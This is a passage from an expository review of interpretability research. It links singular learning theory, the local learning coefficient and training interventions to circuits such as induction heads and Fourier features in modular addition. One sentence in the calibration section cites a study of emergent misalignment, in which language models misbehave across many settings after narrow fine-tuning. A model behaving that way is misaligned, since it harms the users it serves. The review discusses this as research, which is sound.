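Without weight decay, the heads still specialised and the LLC still fell sharply between steps 1,985 and 10,066. The division between heads was noisier, and it was clearest for numbers below 20. This network also reached the lowest loss of any trained in the study. Weight decay therefore made the division cleaner in this task but wasn't necessary for it.

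The effect of weight decay depended strongly on layer normalisation. With weight decay but no normalisation, the network first settled into a very simple structure that was right only 20% of the time. It improved much later but never reached 100% accuracy. With neither, the network could sort by about step 391, and its heads later divided part of the range. Urdshals and Urdshals suspect that weight decay had pushed the unnormalised network towards simple patterns before it learned to sort. Varying weight decay only in networks with normalisation would not have revealed this effect.

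The training data had a larger effect on the type of structure. The researchers varied the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. With an average gap of about 5, the results depended on how much the gaps varied:

| Variance of the gaps | Final structure |
|---|---|
| 4.9 to 6.8 | One head does nearly all the sorting |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies, and the other makes small corrections by suppressing copying |
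| 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads divide the range of numbers |

They suggest that varied lists give the network a use for two full heads, while simpler lists let weight decay shrink one of them. They didn't test whether changing the strength of weight decay would move these thresholds.

The starting point also mattered. A network whose heads had divided the range changed to copying and suppression when the researchers trained it further on lists with small gaps. Training in the other direction didn't reverse the change. The copying-and-suppression network had a considerably lower LLC, and the researchers expect solutions with a lower LLC to be harder to leave. This network also had a much higher loss on the other type of list, so the simpler solution was more specialised, as in the regression model.

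Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that networks naturally tend toward simpler solutions. The result supports this for one small task and shows that the tendency there doesn't require weight decay. It doesn't identify the cause, because the network without weight decay was still trained with Adam, random batches and a particular learning rate, any of which could have contributed.

### When training examples affect induction heads

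The LLC is a single number for the whole network and doesn't show which data caused a change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) uses the same kind of sampling to measure how strongly one part of the data affects another at each point in training. The method records the loss on two tokens during the walk around a checkpoint. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving one token more weight in training should also lower the loss on the other.

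The theory predicts that this influence can peak while a network is changing between two solutions. Let p be the posterior probability of the new solution, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in average loss between the solutions on the two tokens. The change adds the following term to the covariance of the losses:

p × (1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

If both differences are 2, the term is 1 at the midpoint, where p = 0.5. It is 0.36 when p = 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.04 when p = 0.01 or 0.99. The peak should be highest for the tokens on which the two solutions differ most.

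Lee and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They measured influence between repeated random sequences that had no tokens in common, only the repetition. The influence between the repeated halves rose suddenly as induction heads formed, while the influence between the unrepeated halves stayed low. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did, so in this case the new measure confirmed the change but did not detect it earlier.

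They then tested whether timing matters by intervening on training. In a model with 3 million parameters, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 in different runs. All runs had the same initial weights and data order. In the unaltered run, the induction score peaked at about step 9,000.

Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the induction circuit or prevented it from forming properly. When the window started at step 2,000, the extra weight had little effect on when the circuit formed. When it started at step 4,000 or 5,000, the score rose rapidly during the window. These results broadly matched the influence measured in the unaltered run, where induction tokens at first interfered with one another and later helped one another.

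In the patterning experiments, by contrast, extra weight on induction tokens made the heads form sooner. The two results are compatible if the benefit in later steps outweighs any early harm. But Lee and colleagues report only one run for each window, so repeating the experiment with other seeds would show whether the early harm recurs.

### A test in a billion-parameter model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, asked whether geometry and circuits agree in Pythia-1B. They identify three obstacles to answering this in a large language model:

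1. Researchers had no circuit in such a model, identified without using geometry, to compare the measurements with.
2. The usual sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, so it no longer describes the trained network. A pull strong enough to prevent this overwhelms the effect of the loss.
3. Close to a trained network, the LLC estimate depends mostly on curvature, so researchers must measure curvature separately to find out whether the theory adds anything.

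To overcome the first obstacle, the researchers used interventions to find a circuit for closing brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLPs). These encode the brackets, keep track of which are open, identify the type needed, convert it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. When they removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

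For the second obstacle, they made small random changes to one component's weights at a time and kept only those that barely altered the model's predictions. They did this at every public checkpoint and compared the geometry with the effect of deleting each component. The correlations below are between changes from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step:

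| Geometric measure | Compared with | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | Effect of deleting the same component | 0.51 |
| Total curvature | Typical effect of deleting any component | 0.50 |
| Total curvature | Effect of deleting a random other component | 0.26 |
| Number of constrained directions | Same component, outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| Number of constrained directions | Same component, inside the circuit | 0.09 |

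Most of the correlation of 0.51 between geometry and mechanism reflects a trend that all the components share. A component's curvature followed the typical effect across the whole model almost as well as it followed the component's own effect.

The number of constrained directions is closer to the LLC and more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growing importance of components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that the loss already constrained. The LLC is insensitive to this kind of growth, for the same reason that w² and 100w² have the same LLC.

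Another measure, based on how the predictions curve as a component's whole output is scaled up or down, had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of deleting the component. This is less surprising, since deletion is an extreme case of scaling down the output.

The third obstacle, and the most serious for the theory, is that effects beyond curvature contributed a median of only 0.032% of the estimate at one representative setting. Singular learning theory differs from older methods mainly in how it treats directions where curvature is zero. If curvature accounts for nearly the whole estimate in practice, researchers could get almost the same information with less computation by measuring curvature alone.

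The study covers one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate and deletion ranked components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was 0.16.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian learning

Gradient descent follows one path through the weights, while Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. The n in the free-energy formula is also the number of examples, not training steps. Lee and colleagues call the link between the two processes the main theoretical gap in their framework. To support the link, Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. There, both processes moved abruptly from one solution to another, and the estimated LLC changed at the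 same time. This shows that the analogy can hold in a very small network.

The objection applies most to using free energy to explain why a network became simpler, because that explanation requires gradient descent to share the Bayesian preference for low free energy. Researchers can still use the LLC to detect changes however the network was trained, because the LLC is a property of the loss.

The LLC is also strictly defined only at a minimum, which most checkpoints haven't reached. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the method to networks trained by reinforcement learning, and argues that the estimate is meaningful near any local minimum of the quantity it uses as a loss.

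### Calibrating the estimate

A strong pull has a cost. If the loss has curvature μ in some direction, that direction contributes:

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

In their main experiment, Urdshals and Urdshals used nβ ≈ 82 and γ = 56. With these settings, a direction with a curvature of 0.68 contributes 0.25 to the estimated LLC instead of the theoretical 0.5, and one with a curvature of 0.068 contributes about 0.05. The estimate therefore depends on how sharply the loss curves, even though the LLC itself doesn't.

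*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models that misbehave in many settings after training on a narrow task, gives an extreme example. The pull was so much stronger than the curvature that the estimate couldn't distinguish an ordinary minimum from a degenerate one. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) found a related problem by adding a bump to a flat surface. The estimate detected a wide bump at a height of about 0.1, but detected a narrow one only at a height of 1 or more, because few data points fell on the narrow bump.

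Hoogland and colleagues recommend trying many settings for the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimator and checking for known failures, such as a sampling walk that moves away to a better solution. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known, and found it accurate. Urdshals and Urdshals note that the order of LLC estimates during training is more trustworthy than their exact values.

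That answer works for finding stages in a single run, because the boundaries depend only on the shape of the curve. Comparing training recipes is harder, because researchers often adjust the sampler for each one. For the list-sorting network without weight decay, Urdshals and Urdshals used one-tenth of the step size they used for the standard network. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size varied by a factor of 300 across five experiments. A difference in LLC between two recipes could partly reflect these adjustments.

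### Matching stages to circuits

Hoogland and colleagues found changes in the model that coincided with most of the stages, but a training run contains many changes to choose from, and a stage lasting thousands of steps is likely to include at least one. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal connection between the LLC and the circuits. They found similar stages with other random seeds, which makes a chance match less likely but doesn't rule out a common cause.

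The experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Wang and Murfet provide causal evidence that some measurements based on this theory can predict the effect of changing the data, but those measurements are covariances between losses, not the LLC. A more direct test of the LLC would be to change the training recipe so that induction heads form earlier or later, then check whether the boundaries in the LLC curve move with them.

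### Varying the recipe

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. The LLC therefore differed between training recipes that the training loss did not distinguish. But the researchers didn't examine the networks' circuits, so the lower values could reflect different mechanisms or simpler versions of the same one.

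Of these studies, only the list-sorting study changed several parts of the training setup and tracked both the LLC and the circuits. It varied weight decay, normalisation, the number of heads and the data, but not the optimiser. Hoogland and colleagues mainly compared seeds and tasks, Lee and colleagues changed the weight of some tokens for short periods, and Ji and colleagues studied a single public training run.

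## Whether these studies join the two kinds of explanation

Most researchers study either the training recipe or the finished circuit, and some have argued that their half of the problem is the one that leads to understanding.

### The case for explaining a network by its training

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that we understand the code that trains a network far better than the network it produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it recognises a cat by inspecting them. Other neuroscientists have proposed that objectives, learning rules and architectures, the parts of a network that people design, should also guide the study of the brain.

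The main argument is that most of what a network knows can't be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and a player who learned a few rules would still have a lot to learn. Lillicrap and Kording expect everyday knowledge to resemble Go. Their example is balloons, which are rubber or foil and often held by children or clowns. A network that knows such things must store them, so a short description would leave most of them out. The training recipe can be short because this knowledge comes from the data.

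They also argue that the recipe is more useful. Someone who knew the loss, architecture and learning rule could build other networks, while someone given a trained image network but knowing nothing about training could use it for little except its original task.

This kind of explanation can work without identifying any circuit. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which image-recognition networks were shown images of objects with mismatched textures, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant, and relied more on texture than on shape. Researchers used this finding to design training that reduced the bias, and later work suggested that the bias came from the training data, not the architecture. Researchers could explain and change the behaviour without knowing how the networks computed their answers.

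### The case for circuits

Circuit researchers answer that the training recipe doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns. For example, Wang and Murfet's bracket-matching networks learned either of two rules that both fit the training data, and we can't tell from the objective which rule a particular network uses.

Bereska and Gavves describe the aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) expresses the belief that this is possible with effort comparable to interpreting biological networks.

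Lillicrap and Kording allow that it may be possible one day. They would be satisfied by an intermediate language in which people could write powerful networks without training them. Morwani and colleagues have already met a small version of this standard by working out the weights of a network that does modular addition correctly. But modular addition, like tic-tac-toe, has a short rule, so their success doesn't refute the argument about compression.

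### The case for history

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticises researchers who explain a trained model without looking at how it developed. She compares them to naturalists before Darwin, who could tell a pleasing story about any animal's traits but had no good way to test it.

She draws on evolution to suggest four possibilities for a structure in a trained network. It might be a leftover that has lost its function, like the human tailbone. It might depend on an earlier structure, compete with another one, or be a side effect of training. Research on induction heads has examples of at least three of these. Xu found heads that had once performed induction but no longer contributed to it. The clamping experiments showed that parts of the circuit depend on one another during training, and Musat and colleagues described competition between induction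 and memorisation.

In Saphra's own example, her co-authors trained the same kind of text classifier with different random seeds and found that the networks fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the networks in separate basins, or low regions of the loss. But one cluster might have contained networks at an earlier stage, which would join the other if training continued. They couldn't have told these cases apart from the final networks alone, but checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it over time, while some others did move to the better cluster.

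In the essay, Saphra accepts that history is not enough for causal claims, which require interventions, and that researchers can establish some simple facts, such as which inputs activate a neuron, from the finished model. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, makes the broader criticism that most circuit research describes what a model computes without explaining why that computation developed.

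### Two questions about one network

Biologists have long separated questions of this kind. In 1963, the animal behaviour researcher Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, which mechanism produces it, and how it develops during the animal's life. A biologist who finds the brain circuit for a bird's song and one who finds out how young birds learn to sing are answering different questions, so both can be right.

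*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* adapts the four questions to AI. It places training data, architecture and other settings under development, and circuits under mechanism. An objective-level explanation then accounts for why a circuit arose, and a circuit-level one for how it works.

The analogy with biology is loose. Saphra compares training to evolution, but in the AI version of Tinbergen's questions, training counts as development and "evolution" means pressures, such as market forces, that shape which models people build. Training resembles development because it changes a single network over time. It also somewhat resembles natural selection, because it favours whatever lowers the loss, as selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce.

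The word "level" can also be misleading. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. *Multilevel Interpretability* connects the training objective with the first of these, the top level. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of training at the bottom. It calls this theory the physics of deep learning, circuit research the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality the psychology. Both schemes are reasonable, but they order different things, and Marr's levels describe a working system but leave out its history. It is clearer to say that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions about the same network.

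Simon and colleagues expect circuit research and the theory of training to help each other. Circuit researchers often assume that a circuit occupies a limited part of the network, or that each feature matters for only a few inputs. A theory of training could show when these assumptions should hold. Circuit researchers also give theorists specific things to explain, as they have with Fourier features and induction heads.

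### What a link between them requires

Two explanations can both be right without being connected. One researcher might explain why training favours small weights, and another might describe the Fourier circuit, without either showing that the two are related. Philosophers who analyse explanation in terms of interventions set a stricter standard.

On James Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, and it must not coincide with a change in some other cause of Y. Raising weight decay λ while holding the other settings fixed is a good intervention on λ, so if the circuit changes, λ is one of its causes. It is a poor intervention on the weight norm, because λ also affects training in other ways.

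Carl Craver applied similar ideas to the relation between a mechanism and its parts. On his account, we have good evidence that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if both changing the part changes the behaviour and producing the behaviour changes what the part does. Induction heads meet both conditions in small models. Deleting them reduces copying from context, and giving the model repeated text makes them attend to the token that should come next.

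The recipe causes the circuit to form during training, and the working circuit then helps produce each answer. These are different relations, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Barez and colleagues apply this distinction to induction heads. Deleting a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the head formed. They regard the smeared-key experiment as evidence for the second claim, because it changed when and where the circuit could form.

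Many circuit researchers already hold claims about the circuit itself to a causal standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines the field partly by its search for causes inside a model that explain the model's behaviour. But Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) say in *Mechanistic?* that only the narrowest technical sense of "mechanistic" requires a causal claim, and that a broader sense covers any study of a model's internals.

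Interventions can mislead too. Saphra points out that they can put a model in conditions it isn't robust to, so it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the part under study. A result is more convincing if deleting a circuit removes the behaviour and restoring or supplying the circuit brings it back.

### Three tests

These accounts don't provide a test designed for training recipes and circuits. The following three are this reference's own:

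1. **Changing the recipe changes the circuit.** Researchers have to identify the circuit from the network's internals, because a change in accuracy could have other causes.
2. **The change in the circuit accounts for the change in behaviour.** Removing, restoring or supplying the circuit while keeping the recipe fixed should undo or reproduce the change.
3. **The joint account predicts something that neither explanation predicts alone.** Otherwise, the two might simply be true side by side.

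Biderman and colleagues illustrate the third test with an example from Darwin. In 1862, Darwin saw an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted a moth with an equally long proboscis, which he could infer only by combining the flower's structure with its need for an insect to pollinate it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

Circuit efficiency provides a comparable case in modular addition. Researchers predicted ungrokking, the loss of generalisation when a network is trained further on less data, by combining two facts. Weight decay favours small weights, and the memorising and generalising circuits need weights of different sizes to produce the same outputs. Neither the effect of weight decay nor a description of the Fourier circuit would be enough on its own to predict what happens when we remove training data.

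Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress differently, by whether researchers can predict the results of training, intervene during training, and design a procedure that produces chosen properties. They warn that someone could do all three by fitting curves or searching through settings, without understanding why the procedure works. The intervention and design tests are meant to exclude such cases.

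| Study | Recipe changes circuit | Circuit accounts for behaviour | New joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Partly: less data led to memorisation, judged mainly by test accuracy | Partly: Nanda and colleagues deleted the same kind of circuit, but not during ungrokking | Yes: ungrokking, at a threshold that λ barely affects |
| Margin maximisation (Morwani and colleagues) | Partly: trained networks matched the derived circuit, less exactly with ReLU and an ordinary penalty | Not tested: training included every possible sum | Yes: all frequencies appear, with a calculated margin |
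| Norm clamp (Truong and colleagues) | Not shown: the evidence is about when accuracy rose | Not shown, for the same reason | No: the law summarises waiting times and contains no circuit |
| Optimiser swaps (Wang; Dragutinović and colleagues) | Partly: representations differed, but the algorithm may not have | Partly: answers to new combinations changed along with the representation | Partly: learning all components together predicts less shared structure |
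| Activation clamping (*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*) | Partly: extra classes delayed matching, and extra labels delayed copying | Yes: supplying parts of the circuit shortened or removed the plateau | Partly: the three-part account explains why the two delays differ |
| Patterning (Wang and Murfet) | Yes: changing token weights prevented, hastened or multiplied induction heads | Partly: answers to ambiguous bracket strings shifted | Yes: internal measurements selected effective data, though one change worked for an unexpected reason |

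None of the six studies passes every test. Patterning comes closest, and activation clamping supplies much of what it lacks, so the link between the two kinds of explanation is strongest for induction heads. But the evidence comes from two different networks, a language model and a small transformer that labels images. Changing the data and clamping the circuit in the same model would be more convincing.

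For modular addition, the evidence is strong on two points. Ablations show that the finished network relies on its Fourier circuit, and predictions from the efficiency argument proved correct. The evidence linking the training recipe to the circuit is weaker, because many experiments change the recipe and then measure only accuracy or training time. The norm clamp experiment ranks lowest in the table because it doesn't connect training time to a circuit, although it was carefully controlled and achieved its purpose of finding out how the norm affects timing.

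The margin maximisation theorem derives the circuit from the loss, so someone who favours objective-level explanation could argue that circuit research wasn't needed. But the proof explains how the network adds only when we recognise the resulting waves as steps in a computation.

### One recipe, several circuits

Networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds can form different circuits. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, only the frequencies changed. Biderman and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which runs near the threshold where an ability appears can fall into clusters that generalise differently depending on the seed. Research they cite connects these clusters to different internal mechanisms. If the same recipe can produce either mechanism, it doesn't seem to explain why a particular network has the one it does.

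The best reply is that a training recipe can explain how likely each circuit is to form. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never develop it. Similarly, the bracket strings that Wang and Murfet added changed how many networks learned to count, which is enough to make them a cause on Woodward's account.

What counts as an unexplained difference also depends on the question. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who average over seeds have decided to treat the details of each run as noise, often without saying so. That is sensible when explaining why networks add by a Fourier method, but not when explaining why one network uses frequency 42, which requires its initial weights and training history. Biderman and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking what would happen if we reshuffled the training data and retrained, and asking how a particular example affected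 this model.

The available evidence supports this reply by suggesting that variation among large models is limited. In work that Barez and colleagues review, language models trained with different seeds generally gained abilities at similar stages and developed similar representations, although some runs differed substantially. Recipe-level explanations therefore have something stable to explain, but researchers need several seeds to identify it.

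### Several recipes, one circuit

Conversely, different training recipes can produce the same circuit. Nanda and colleagues found that networks learned Fourier methods with either weight decay or dropout, so weight decay can't be the whole reason such circuits form.

Simon and colleagues collect evidence of convergence in larger networks. Two quite different architectures for generating images produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, though even identical pictures wouldn't prove that the circuits are identical. Networks trained on different data, or with different objectives, often develop similar representations. They caution that apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

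If different training recipes produce the same circuit, that changes which part of the recipe we should regard as the cause. If weight decay and dropout lead to the same circuit, the better explanation may be something they share, such as the tendency Nanda and colleagues suggested, to spread a computation over many neurons. If almost every recipe led to the same circuit, the data or the task would explain most of it, and the optimiser would explain little. Either result would still connect training to the circuit.

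How far networks converge is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on how finely we describe their circuits. McCracken and colleagues describe clock and pizza networks as converging on one algorithm, while Zhong and colleagues describe them as using different algorithms.

### Where the weight norm belongs

Much of the research on modular addition uses the weight norm to connect training with circuits, but the norm isn't clearly part of either. The trainer sets the weight decay, while the norm changes during training and depends on the data. The norm also isn't a computation, and networks with the same norm can contain different circuits. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* lists it among the constraints on a network, along with the number of parameters and the nonlinear functions. Simon and colleagues mention it as one possible measure of the complexity that training might minimise.

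This objection is not serious on Woodward's account, which does not require every cause to belong to one of two levels. A quantity can connect a training recipe to a circuit if researchers can change that quantity separately and show what follows. The efficiency argument uses the norm as such a quantity, because weight decay penalizes a large norm and some circuits need a larger norm than others to produce the same logits.

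It is harder to show that the norm itself is the cause, because the clamp also changes the size of the logits. The norm is a plausible link in some small networks, but researchers may need a different quantity for language models, which usually have layer normalisation.

### Small tasks and language models

The strongest objection is that these connections may exist only because the tasks are so simple. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* acknowledged in 2023 that most circuit research had used small or toy models. Barez and colleagues note that grokking experiments differ from language-model training in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes through the data, and that nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative results transfer to language models.

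Theories of training have the opposite limitation. Simon and colleagues want a theory of average behaviour in realistic networks, and they expect it to fail in many small or specially constructed cases, which are the ones where researchers know the circuits best. Each kind of explanation could therefore succeed in networks where the other is weak.

Joining the two kinds of explanation for one behaviour doesn't require a complete description of the model. Induction heads apply a short, general rule inside language models that also store an enormous number of facts. Researchers have promoted or suppressed these heads by changing the training data, in models with up to a billion parameters. Barez and colleagues describe another case in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appeared before the models improved on a grammar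 test, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement.

The compression argument also fails to distinguish what a network knows from how it uses that knowledge. No short description could contain every fact about balloons, but there may be a short description of how a model retrieves those facts. In another study that Barez and colleagues review, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly. Researchers could explain how such a circuit forms and works without listing the facts it recalls.

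This is a partial answer. In Scherlis's test, the simple rule accounted for only part of what even induction heads contributed. Nobody knows how much of a large model's behaviour comes from mechanisms this easy to describe. If most of it depends on thousands of weak, overlapping mechanisms, the training recipe may remain the better guide to it, as Lillicrap and Kording expect.

### Compatible questions and conflicting answers

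There is a good case that the two kinds of explanation were always compatible. Lillicrap and Kording prefer to study learning "for the moment", because they know of no good description of trained networks. Saphra wants to add training history to the study of trained networks, and Simon and colleagues expect the two fields to depend on each other. They disagree largely about where researchers should spend their time.

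Neuroscientists may have to choose between explaining a brain by its development and explaining it by its internal operations, since nobody can rerun the development of a particular brain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate both the training history and the internal operations of a language model. The practical argument for choosing one kind of explanation is therefore weaker for artificial networks.

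But answers to different questions can still conflict. For example, the largest-margin theorem can't fully explain Nanda and colleagues' transformers, which used only a few of the frequencies it requires. Training history can also correct a circuit-level explanation. A head with a neat attention pattern may look like part of the current mechanism when it is left over from an earlier one. Ablating the head and examining earlier checkpoints can together reveal the mistake.
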